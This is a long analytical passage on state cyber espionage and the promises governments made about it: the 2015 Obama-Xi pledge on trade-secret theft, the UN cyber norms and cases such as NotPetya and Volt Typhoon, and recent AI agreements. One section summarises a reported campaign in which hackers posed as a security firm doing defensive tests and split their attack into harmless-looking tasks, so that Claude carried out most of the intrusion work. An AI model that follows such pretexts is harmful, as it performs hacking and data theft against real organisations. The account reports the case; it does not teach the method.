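In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to hack companies to steal trade secrets for other companies. This was a political commitment with no inspectors. It banned only that use of hacking, and both countries could keep their hacking tools. Outsiders have a better chance of noticing a broken promise of this kind than they had with the Soviet germ weapons programme, because the hacked company's computers may hold traces of the intruder.

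### What Obama and Xi promised

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the promise in Washington on 25 September 2015. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business data, but only if the thief meant to give companies or industries a competitive advantage.

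The two governments also agreed to set up a hotline, answer each other's requests for help dealing with malicious hacking, and hold high-level talks twice a year, where officials would review how quickly and how well each side answered those requests. The officials' task did not include judging whether either government was keeping its promise not to steal trade secrets.

The promise did not cover spying for national security. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, writes that Washington accepted such spying as legitimate, and that no Chinese leader had previously recognised the American distinction between it and commercial theft. Neither president said where one ended and the other began. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) attributes the theft of 22 million records from the US government's personnel office to China.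 The promise would not have forbidden that theft, because the records gave no company an advantage.

Obama said in *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (White House, 2015) that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. If so, Washington gave up almost nothing by making the promise, much as Nixon had given up little under the germ weapons ban.

Britain reached a similar agreement with China a month after the US did, and in November 2015 the G20, a group of large economies, adopted almost identical wording. China later made similar promises to Germany and Australia.

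### The pressure on Beijing

American pressure had been building for more than two years. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant publicly traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May 2014 a grand jury indicted five of the unit's officers for hacking six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes these as the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking.

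In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze foreign hackers' assets. By the end of August the administration was debating "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals, according to *White House mulls sanctioning China over cyber espionage* (Hackett, 2015). On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*).

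Xi was due in Washington the following week and sent his domestic security chief, Meng Jianzhu, ahead of him. Fortune (2015) reported that the talks with Meng achieved a "breakthrough" and that American officials held back the sanctions to avoid spoiling the visit. Standing beside Xi, Obama said that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and that he could still apply sanctions for past or future hacking.

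The order of events makes it likely that the threat led to the promise, but it does not show that either one changed what Chinese hackers did.

### Why a breach was hard to prove

An accuser had to show that someone had stolen business secrets, that the Chinese government had carried out or knowingly supported the theft, and that the government's aim was to help companies compete. Victims could often supply evidence of a break-in, but the government's role and aim were much harder to establish.

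It is hard to establish whether a state backed a hack. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of each of China's 1.3 billion people, and Obama said he completely understood. The security firm FireEye found that the Chinese groups it followed included military units, contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals. *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that the word "knowingly" in the agreement may even have encouraged Beijing to make its role easier to deny.

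The purpose of a theft was even harder to establish. A navigation program can guide an airliner or a missile, so a spy might steal it for an airline's supplier, the air force or both. To find out, an outsider would have to trace the stolen file into a Chinese company. Even the 2014 indictment did not trace the files taken from one of the main victims it named, the American arm of the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, to a particular company. Prosecutors implied that the hackers had passed the files to Chinese solar exporters, but the China specialist Greg Austin told MIT Technology Review that about 400 firms fitted that description.

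The Biological Weapons Convention has the same weakness. Article I also judges an activity by its purpose, so a government can admit to the activity and deny the motive.

### What FireEye counted

The best public data on Chinese behaviour come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, using evidence from its investigations and from the equipment and monitoring services it sold. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it identified 262 "compromises", in which a group entered a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries and territories.

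FireEye's chart of active compromises has no printed figures, but Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, and MIT Technology Review give several of the monthly totals:

| Date | Active compromises | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | About 60 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 |
| September 2013 | Just over 70, the peak | |
| Mid-2014 | Sustained decline begins | The United States indicts five officers in May |
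| Start of September 2015 | About 10 | Washington prepares sanctions; the promise follows on 25 September |
| May 2016 | Under 10 | |

Monthly totals of 60 or 70 would add up to more than 262 within five months, so FireEye must have counted an intrusion again in every month that it stayed active. The decline therefore reflects both fewer new break-ins and the end of old ones. If a government told its hackers not to start new operations, the monthly totals would fall gradually, as they did here.

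The number of active compromises fell by about 60 between its peak and the start of September 2015, before the two presidents had promised anything. Only about 10 remained that the promise could have ended. FireEye concluded that the agreement was part of a change that had been under way for more than a year. It did notice a further drop shortly before Xi's visit, and suspected that Beijing might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity.

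The timing limits how much of the decline the promise can explain, but the promise could still have been useful. Hacking might have risen again after Xi went home if he had not made it, and counts of hacks cannot show whether that would have happened.

Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye still saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group had been attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States since mid-2014 without changing its tools. Another seemed to have stopped attacking American organisations, but it kept taking over servers in the United States, presumably to use against victims elsewhere.

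These intrusions did not clearly break the promise. FireEye described ten cases from the period but did not report seeing trade secrets leave the network in any of them. In some, the intruders had collected passwords or installed a back door, a hidden way of returning later. In others, they had gathered files and seemed ready to remove them. Some of these files were on technology used in American military projects, and stealing them could have counted as ordinary spying.

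### How far the count can be trusted

FireEye could see only some of the world's networks, mainly those of its customers. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*, Oren Falkowitz, a former National Security Agency analyst, said the sample was too small to show a rise or a fall. FireEye replied that it had enough evidence to show a marked decline, but not always enough to identify which groups had slowed down.

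The last months in the count are the least reliable. Companies can take months to discover an intruder, so FireEye had probably not yet found some of the break-ins of early 2016 when it published its report that June. Late discovery can't explain much of the decline between mid-2014 and mid-2015, because victims had at least a year to notice those intrusions. But if hackers were getting better at hiding, some intrusions might never have appeared in the figures.

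MIT Technology Review reported that NSA director Michael Rogers and CIA director John Brennan, whose agencies have their own sources, also described a decline in 2016. FireEye had no commercial reason to invent one. In August 2016 it announced layoffs of about a tenth of its staff, which its executives blamed on the fall in Chinese activity. Detected hacking almost certainly declined, but theft may have declined less.

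### Why the hacking declined

American officials credited their own pressure for the decline. John Carlin, who oversaw the 2014 indictment at the Justice Department, compared the mix of charges, sanctions and diplomacy to a giant "No trespassing" sign. The decline did begin soon after the indictment, and publicity had made each new theft more embarrassing for Beijing. But the timing alone is weak evidence, because much else was changing in China.

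Xi had come to power in late 2012 and started a campaign against corruption, which reached deep into the army. Segal, a specialist on China at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that many military hackers had been using official equipment after work to steal for private profit. The campaign threatened that business. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought China was keeping to the agreement only because it wanted to modernise its army and reduce corruption, which would mean Xi had promised Obama something he had already decided to do.

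The army's reorganisation is a less convincing explanation for the early decline. China created its Strategic Support Force, which brought military hackers under one command, in December 2015, after most of the decline had happened. But Xi had begun centralising control of cyber policy in early 2014, so preparations for the reorganisation may have had some effect.

Hackers may also have become more selective. Austin thought that China had moved from "vacuum cleaner" spying, in which hackers copied everything and sorted it later, to more precise theft. The older method swept up pricing data along with technical designs, so it may have made some military spying look commercial. Segal quotes Dave Aitel, a former NSA official, as saying that hackers who can break into any target don't need to break into all of them.

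The Russian security firm Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. American pressure may have pushed hackers towards other victims. The rise would also be consistent with the Chinese army having told its hackers to stop stealing from companies and concentrate on military secrets.

These causes probably worked together. Pressure gave Xi a reason to rein in hackers whose private business he already disliked, and better methods let the state continue the most valuable theft while giving up the rest. The promise came too late to have caused most of the decline.

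### The evidence that China broke its promise

*Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), by the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, found that Chinese hacking had continued three years after the promise, but at a lower volume than before it. Most of the known Chinese operations against American private industry targeted defence contractors with security clearances, or technology and communications firms whose products support government and private networks. Beijing could defend many of these firms as national security targets.

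In April 2018, CNAS similarly found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions since 2015 that blatantly broke the agreement's terms, because ambiguous wording had left a grey zone that China could exploit. This finding concerns proof of violations, so China could still have cheated a good deal.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, was less cautious. With partners in the United States and Germany, it examined China's promises to those two countries and Australia. *Hacking for ca$h*, a summary published in ASPI's The Strategist in September 2018, reported that China was clearly, or likely to be, in breach of all three. Commercial theft had moved from the army to hackers connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, which reportedly had much better technique.

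Much of the public evidence in ASPI's summary only weakly supports this verdict. For Germany, it cites an industry survey in which 53 percent of companies reported cyber espionage, but the survey did not attribute all of it to China. For Australia, it cites an attack on a mining company before the agreement and another on a university, which is not a commercial rival. ASPI and its partners also interviewed government officials, who may have known more than they could publish.

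The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China’s Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (November 2018) reported that Chinese theft was becoming more frequent and more sophisticated. It cited the security firms CrowdStrike, which had seen Chinese state hacking increase in pace and volume, and FireEye, which had seen dormant groups return. This is consistent with the finding of lower volume, since hacking can rise from a low base. But the office was defending tariffs on China, and some of its evidence, such as the diversion of internet traffic through China, does not concern stolen trade secrets.

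The strongest public case came on 20 December 2018, when American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. They alleged that the men belonged to a group known as APT10 and worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* describes a campaign, from at least 2014 into 2018, against firms that run other companies' computer systems.

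According to the charges, the hackers planted malicious software on a service provider's computers and stole its administrators' passwords. They then used the passwords to enter the networks of the provider's clients, encrypted the files they wanted, and moved them through other clients' computers before taking them out. The victims were in at least 12 countries and included a mining company, a car parts supplier and a drilling company.

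These charges come closer than the earlier evidence to describing a full breach of the promise. They allege a link to the state, and it is hard to see a national security reason for stealing from a car parts supplier. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein quoted the 2015 promise and said the alleged conduct violated it. Australia's cyber security chief, Alastair MacGibbon, said the campaign may have affected thousands of companies worldwide, and Caixin Global's *Australia Blasts China for Allegedly Hacking Australian Companies* (2018) described the thefts as a breach of China's 2017 promise to Australia. But no court has tested the charges, and the Justice Department's announcement did not identify a Chinese company that received the stolen secrets.

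APT10's method also shows a flaw in counting break-ins. An intruder who enters one service provider may reach dozens of its clients, and can steal more than one who breaks into ten companies separately. Segal argued in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* that governments should measure economic harm instead of the number of attacks. That is a better measure in principle, but it requires knowing what the thieves took and who used it, which outsiders are least likely to learn.

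China denied accusations that it was stealing trade secrets. In November 2018, when Australian media reported a surge in Chinese thefts of company secrets, a foreign ministry spokesman called the claims "without foundation in fact", according to GPS Daily's *Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets*. Chinese officials had also dismissed such accusations in 2013, before the promise, so the denials are not evidence that the promise created a new stigma.

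China probably did break its promise, on a smaller scale than the theft that had provoked it.

### Why the threat did not stop the theft

ASPI judged that Beijing seemed to believe more skilful and selective hacking had reduced Western frustration to a level that Western governments would tolerate. A variation on the calculation from the first section, again with invented numbers, shows how a threat can lead a government to hack more quietly instead of stopping. In this example, a government can hack companies noisily, for a gain of 10 and a 50 percent chance of exposure, or quietly, for a gain of 7 and a 10 percent chance of exposure. The example leaves out any losses the government faces at home. If exposure brings a loss of only 5, noisy hacking is worth $10 - 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5$ and quiet hacking is worth 6.5, so the government hacks noisily.

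Now a threat of sanctions raises the penalty for exposure to 30. Noisy hacking is worth −5 and quiet hacking 4, so the government switches to quiet hacking, and observers see a steep decline. The government would stop hacking altogether only if the penalty exceeded 70 or quiet hackers became more likely to be exposed.

The American threat also became less closely tied to the promise. In 2018 President Donald Trump's administration put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese imports. Hacking was one of the four complaints behind the tariffs, alongside China's rules on foreign ownership, technology licensing and investment abroad. China could not expect to escape the tariffs just by ending commercial hacking, so the tariffs gave it little reason to keep its promise. A CrowdStrike executive linked the growing number of breaches to the trade conflict.

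Burke suggests that Xi may have seen the promise as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Trump took office. Trump's administration also began to treat economic security as part of national security. If Beijing reasoned the same way, it could classify the theft of a commercial chip design as spying for national defence.

Outside observation worked better than the threat. The US government issued a public alert about the attacks on service providers in April 2017, 19 months after the promise. By contrast, the first senior insider left the Soviet germ weapons programme 17 years after Moscow signed the treaty. Security firms exposed hackers to protect their customers and build their reputations, so the United States did not have to rely on its spies or on Chinese cooperation.

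This monitoring left little room for false assurance in Washington. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called himself "somewhat of a skeptic" when the two presidents made the promise. Nine months later Suzanne Spaulding of the Department of Homeland Security led a delegation to Beijing for talks under the agreement, and she later said that the Chinese knew "the jury is still out". Companies may have been less careful. FireEye's shrinking business could mean that they were spending less on defence, but it could also mean that there were fewer break-ins for the firm to investigate.

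Countries that accused China of breaking the promise could cite a text that Xi had accepted, and by December 2018 the United States and Australia were both accusing China of the same hacking campaign. But the text set no penalty. The United States charged two hackers that month, but they were in China and could avoid trial by staying there.

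## The United Nations norms for state conduct in cyberspace (2015 to 2026)

Three months before Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their promise on trade secrets, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations on eleven norms for state conduct in cyberspace. The norms are political commitments that cover more dangerous hacking than commercial theft, such as attacks that cut off electricity. They do not ban owning the tools for such attacks, and no inspector or court decides whether a state has complied.

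The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015) without a vote on 23 December 2015. The resolution welcomed the experts' report and called on all members to be guided by it (UNIDIR, 2026). In March 2021 every UN member agreed to comply with the norms, according to The Record's *Cyber norms serving their purpose despite ongoing attacks, says U.S. official*.

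### What the norms cover

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains the full wording, which comes down to this:

| Subject | What states should do or avoid |
|---|---|
| Stability | Cooperate to make cyberspace more secure and to prevent harmful practices |
| Blame | Consider the context, the consequences and the difficulty of attribution after an incident |
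| Territory | Not knowingly allow their territory to serve for internationally wrongful acts |
| Crime and terrorism | Consider how to share information and help one another prosecute |
| Human rights | Respect privacy and free expression online |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, contrary to international law |
| Protecting infrastructure | Defend their own critical infrastructure |
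| Requests for help | Assist states whose infrastructure is under attack, and curb attacks coming from their own territory |
| Supply chains | Keep products trustworthy and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools |
| Software flaws | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies |
| Emergency response teams | Not harm other states' teams, and not use their own for attacks |

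Most of the norms are things a government should do, but the three on territory, emergency response teams and attacks on infrastructure mainly restrain it.

The infrastructure norm leaves a lot of room for argument because an attack breaks it only if the damage is intentional and the attack already violates international law. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) therefore asked what a non-binding norm adds when binding law already forbids such attacks. The most likely answer is clarity, because an accuser can point to one sentence about infrastructure instead of arguing over the legal principle of non-intervention.

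But that sentence does not define critical infrastructure. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from the Berlin think tank Interface, explains that states consider the definition theirs to decide and that some keep their lists of critical infrastructure secret. German law counts only the larger hospitals as critical, so on a literal reading an attack that shut down a small German hospital might not break the norm.

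The territory norm has a similar weakness. The word "knowingly" lets a government plead ignorance, as the same word did in the promise Obama and Xi made to each other. "Internationally wrongful acts" normally means breaches of international law by states, so a government could argue that the norm does not cover a criminal gang extorting money. The norms on prosecuting crime and answering requests for help partly cover such cases.

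The norm on emergency response teams is the clearest. These teams help a country's networks recover from attacks, and the norm protects them much as the laws of war protect medics. Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, includes it among the norms that states can appear to flout routinely, but all his examples concern crime and infrastructure.

### Ukraine's power grid and NotPetya

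On the day the General Assembly adopted its resolution, hackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored the power within hours by operating switches manually. The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for months, so the vote could hardly have changed their plans. But a year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv.

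The 2015 attack broke the infrastructure norm on almost any reading, since the damage was deliberate and the public lost a service. Russia had a possible defence, because it had been fighting Ukraine since 2014 and the laws of war sometimes allow attacks on a power system that supports an army. Russia did not use this argument, and when American prosecutors eventually brought charges against Russian officers over the attack, it denied them.

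The NotPetya attack of June 2017 did far more damage. Russian military hackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread by itself, wiping computers at banks, ministries and energy companies in Ukraine and at businesses around the world. Three American victims lost nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. CyberScoop cites estimates of up to $10 billion in damage worldwide.

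NotPetya broke the same norm inside Ukraine as the blackouts did. Whether it broke that norm abroad is less clear, because the norm covers only intentional damage and the hackers may not have meant to cripple a Danish shipping company or an American hospital network. The norm therefore does not address the attack's worst feature, its recklessness. The norm on supply chains fits better, since the attackers spread the malware through a trusted software update.

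Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, and the Kremlin denied responsibility. The next month, the United States imposed sanctions on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In July 2020 the European Union first used its new powers to sanction hackers, and its targets included the GRU unit behind NotPetya and the blackouts in Ukraine. *The Attribution Dividend* (2024), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, notes that the EU took care to separate these sanctions from any finding that a state was responsible.

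That October, almost five years after the first blackout, an American grand jury indicted six GRU officers. Lefkow (2020), in *U.S. Charges Russians With Cyberattacks on Ukraine, French Elections, Olympics*, reported that the charges also covered attacks on the 2018 Winter Olympics and on investigators of the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal. The officers were in Russia, where they could not be arrested.

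The record did make Russia's later promises harder to believe. Shortly before the indictment, Russia had offered the United States a "reset" in cyberspace. Assistant Attorney General John Demers said the charges provided "a useful lens" for judging that offer, according to SC Magazine's *U.S. indicts six Russian officers for NotPetya, Ukrainian blackouts, other attacks*.

### Biden's list for Putin

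In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. In May 2021 the Russian criminal group DarkSide did this to the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline operator in the United States. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and filling stations on the East Coast ran short of fuel.

President Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 sectors that should be "off-limits" to attack. They were the sectors that American policy already defined as critical infrastructure, including energy, water, food and health care. Biden said the United States would respond with its own cyber operations if Russia broke these basic norms. He also wanted Putin to act against ransomware gangs.

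The list supplied the definition missing from the UN norm. But Putin did not publicly accept it, so it was more a warning than an agreement. The 16 sectors also cover so much of the American economy that Moscow had reason to doubt Washington would retaliate for every attack on them.

Just over two weeks later another Russian-speaking gang, REvil, attacked customers of the software company Kaseya and disrupted up to 1,500 businesses. Biden telephoned Putin on 9 July, and REvil's websites disappeared within days, though nobody publicly established why. In September a third group attacked a large grain cooperative in Iowa, even though food and agriculture were on the list. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 suspected members of REvil and said it had acted at the United States' request. An American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

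Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended. The arrests had shown that Russia could find these criminals when it had a reason to, so ignorance is a poor excuse for leaving them alone for years. If the territory norm covers criminal gangs, Russia broke it. In June 2024 a ransomware attack delayed blood processing in London and forced the city to limit transfusions.

Russia's own hackers were more careful with Western infrastructure. In *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that Moscow made no serious attempt to use cyber disruption to deter Western countries from supporting Ukraine. Russia had good reason to avoid a direct clash with NATO, with or without a list. Some of its supporters were less restrained. In July 2024 the United States sanctioned two members of the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, a group that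 had interfered with American utilities and had suspected links to the Russian state.

### Espionage and preparation for sabotage

None of the eleven norms mentions espionage. Interface describes spying for national security as a practice that states grudgingly accept, and most international lawyers think no general rule forbids it. A government can therefore read another's secrets without breaking the norms, but it should not cut off the other's electricity. Two Chinese operations with similar names may fall on different sides of that distinction.

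Salt Typhoon, which came to light in 2024, was an intelligence operation inside American telephone companies. It was so extensive that officials advised prominent Americans to use encrypted messaging. Martin thinks retaliating for the operation makes no sense, because the United States benefits greatly from the same kind of spying and presumably does it to China. China denied involvement. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned a Chinese company that it linked to the campaign, but it could not credibly accuse China of breaking the infrastructure norm.

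Western governments worried more about the hacking group Volt Typhoon, which Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exposed in May 2023. The hackers had been active since mid-2021 in American communications, transport, utilities and other sectors, including networks in the Pacific that the US military would need in a war with China. They used the victims' own administrative tools, a method called "living off the land", so they looked like ordinary users. American officials concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis, most probably over Taiwan.

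Whether this broke the norm depends on how one reads the text. It covers activity that "intentionally damages" infrastructure or impairs its operation, and Volt Typhoon had done neither. On a stricter reading, secret access alone breaks the norm, because access to a water plant has no plausible use except disruption and waiting for the damage would defeat the norm's purpose. Interface takes roughly this view, treating preparation for civilian disruption as irresponsible and possibly an illegal threat of force.

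Interface also accepts that outsiders often cannot tell whether hackers intend to disrupt a system, and that the intention can change quickly once they are inside. It suggests looking at the target and at the software the hackers leave behind. A program that can wipe a network or operate a circuit breaker is strong evidence that they intend sabotage. But hackers who use the tools already on a system, known as "living off the land", leave little software to examine, so the case that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage rests heavily on its choice of targets. Microsoft had only moderate confidence that the group was preparing for disruption.

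It is also awkward for the United States to insist on the strict reading. Interface's examples of preparation for sabotage include malware placed in Russia's power grid for use if Russia interfered in elections. American newspapers reported that operation in 2019 and attributed it to the US military. A ban on preparation would constrain the United States, which may be one reason no government has managed to write one into the norms.

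China publicly denied responsibility for Volt Typhoon. Two Chinese organisations published reports linking it to a criminal ransomware gang, and Chinese officials cited them to call the accusations American disinformation. SWP found the claim implausible because ransomware gangs usually announce their attacks to collect a ransom. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, and that the Americans present took the remarks as a warning about Taiwan. If the report is right, the stigma did not stop China from using the intrusions to apply pressure, though it was strong enough to make China do so privately.

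China lost some equipment because Volt Typhoon was exposed. In January 2024 American authorities took down a network of hijacked home and office routers that the group had used to hide its traffic. By August a Microsoft official judged that its operations were continuing unabated. That month researchers reported that the group had broken into internet providers through a previously unknown software flaw. Such flaws are rare and valuable, and using one risks revealing it.

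### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used the company's model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

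Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The hackers got into a small number of the targets. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement.

The campaign was espionage, so it did not break the infrastructure norm. Theft from the chemical manufacturers might have broken the 2015 promise to Obama, but only if the hackers had meant to help Chinese companies compete. The eleven norms apply to states whatever tools they use, so automation did not create a loophole. But it did let a few operators attack many organisations at once, and a state that wanted hidden access to hundreds of water plants could use the same method.

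The campaign also gave outsiders a new way to detect hacking. Security firms such as FireEye had looked for traces on victims' computers, whereas Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions to its model. Those instructions are unusually good evidence of what hackers were trying to do, which is the hardest thing to prove about an operation like Volt Typhoon. But outsiders can see them only when hackers rent a model from a company that watches for misuse, not when they run one on their own machines.

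### Whether the norms have changed what states do

Devanny, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, thinks the norms are self-evident at best, and at worst are flouted so routinely that they undermine confidence in the whole process. He points out that cybercrime and the placing of hidden access in infrastructure have both worsened since 2015. Exposure brings little more than embarrassment, and sheltering criminals has done surprisingly little damage to Russia's reputation.

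Part of Devanny's explanation is that diplomats negotiate the norms, while the soldiers and spies who do the hacking protect their freedom to act. He quotes Dave Aitel, the former NSA official, who said that every government "disagrees internally" about limits on cyber operations. This division keeps $n$ (from the first section) low, because a hacking unit that never wanted the promise will not object when its government breaks it.

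Unlike germ weapons, cyber operations are often exposed and lightly punished. Suppose a rival would again gain 10 from cheating, as in the first section's example, but has a 90 percent chance of being exposed and would then lose only 5. Its expected loss is 4.5, so it still cheats. Better attribution cannot fix this without heavier penalties, so Devanny wants governments to put more effort into compelling states to behave.

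Liesyl Franz, a State Department official, defended the norms in The Record in 2024. She argued that they were meant to give governments an agreed basis for calling out bad conduct, not to be self-enforcing. After hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, for example, the United States and its allies accused China of "irresponsible state behavior". The European Union said the campaign contradicted norms that all UN members had endorsed, but did not say that a state was responsible. The hackers had been spying, but they had also left hundreds of thousands of servers open to criminals, and governments could use the norms to condemn the recklessness without condemning espionage.

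Franz said that joint accusations seemed to have had "at least some effect" but did not say what it was. SWP found no noticeable change in Volt Typhoon's behaviour after governments blamed China. SWP thinks publishing the hackers' methods is more useful, because defenders can then block those methods, at least until the hackers find new ones.

*Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* argues more optimistically, using data on accusations from 2000 to 2023, that repeated public blame can gradually shape what states consider acceptable. Its main case is Iran's attack on Albanian government systems in 2022. Albania responded by breaking off diplomatic relations, a far heavier penalty than most governments face for hacking. Yet within days Albania reported another attack and blamed the same hackers.

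The norms have had more visible results in national policy. *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak, 2026) identified 55 activities through which the European Union implements them within its own borders, including laws on protecting infrastructure and bodies that coordinate responses to attacks. The EU has done better with the norms that require action than with those that require restraint. But Pawlak counted any measure that matched a norm's aims, whether or not the norm had inspired it, and few of the measures mention the UN framework. The EU would probably have adopted some of them, such as protections for power stations, without the norms.

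Critics and defenders of the norms agree on one achievement, help for weaker states. The norms give richer countries a reason to train emergency response teams abroad and to help victims recover. Devanny calls this work arguably the greatest tangible success of cyber diplomacy, but warns that the United States and Britain are cutting their programmes.

There is little direct evidence that the norms have changed how states behave. *Transnationale Verantwortung und Normemergenz im Cyberraum*, a German study, examined the norm that states should stop attacks from their territory. It combined four short case studies with data on cyber conflicts from 2014 to 2016 and found hardly any sign that the norm was preventing attacks. Russia and China in particular weakened it by working through non-state hackers. The data end only a year after the norms appeared, so they could not show a slower change.

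The best argument that something restrains states is that their cyber operations rarely cause physical damage. By October 2024 researchers had publicly tracked only nine pieces of malware built specifically for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and water plants. Interface knew of no state-backed operation that anyone had publicly and directly linked to an injury or death. Martin adds that the leading hostile states have mostly held back from serious disruption.

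As with germ weapons, this restraint has several possible causes. Such attacks are hard to carry out, a government may fear retaliation, and hackers who cause a blackout usually lose access they could have used for spying. In peacetime, China can gain more from threatening American infrastructure than from damaging it. Russia attacked where it was already at war and was more careful where it risked a war with NATO, which suggests that fear of retaliation mattered more than the norm.

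The norms create little false assurance. Under them, states should defend their own infrastructure, and better passwords and backups do not look like preparation for an attack, whereas secret biodefence research can. Supporters of the restraints also gave up little, since every government kept its hacking tools and spies. A promise that requires giving up so little can be worth making even if its effect is small, but it gives governments little reason to believe that a rival will keep it.

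### The Global Mechanism

On 11 July 2025, after four years of talks, a UN working group agreed by consensus to create the Global Mechanism, the first permanent UN forum on cyber security. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls this a major outcome. The forum held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026 under Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador.

Members of the UN Global Mechanism disagree about its purpose. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information security association NAMIB, reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements. Russia, Iran and Cuba have complained that the UN puts too much emphasis on carrying out the existing norms. EU governments answer that states should keep the promises they have already made before negotiating new ones. Violations of a treaty would be as hard to prove as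 violations of the norms, and Russia's record gives others little reason to expect that it would respect a binding rule more than a voluntary one.

Smaller states were more interested in practical help. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, the Dominican Republic's delegate said the norms would remain "words on a page" without such help. Zimbabwe's delegate praised a global directory of officials whom governments can contact during an incident. The directory, a confidence-building measure, could stop a misunderstanding from growing, but it will not reveal a hidden intrusion.

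UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (ICTs are information and communications technologies) reports that delegates also discussed AI. They described it as a tool that finds software flaws automatically, speeds up attacks and lets less skilled hackers carry them out. Some delegations wanted to avoid duplicating the UN's separate discussions on governing AI.

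Like the talks on germ weapons, the forum works by consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a group that campaigns on internet policy, warned that progress would slow if members took this to mean unanimity. Governments have already blocked some outside organisations from taking part by using their right to object. The forum's two working groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping states protect it, were due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026. Neither group is tasked with deciding whether a government has broken a norm.

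## What governments have promised each other about AI (2023 to 2026)

Governments had agreed on broad principles for artificial intelligence before 2023, for example at the G20 in 2019. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it does not cover national defence. Since 2023 governments have also made promises about military AI and the most powerful models, usually in much smaller groups than the one that accepted the cyber norms. These newer promises are political commitments. None gives anyone the right to inspect a laboratory, a data centre or a weapon, or limits how powerful an AI system a country may build.

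| Date | Promise | Who made it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Responsible military use of AI | The United States and more than 50 other governments | Published declaration |
| November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | Published statement |
| February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI weapons | 35 governments, without the United States and China | Published declaration |
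| May 2026 | Talks on AI | The United States and China | Spoken agreement |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The United States and China | Matching public statements |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies | Published declaration |
| 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | The United States and China, by an American account | No published text |
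| 23 November 2026 | UN framework within a year | António Guterres | Proposal |
| 30 November 2026 | Manchester Compact | Britain | Proposal |

### Human control, from The Hague to Lima

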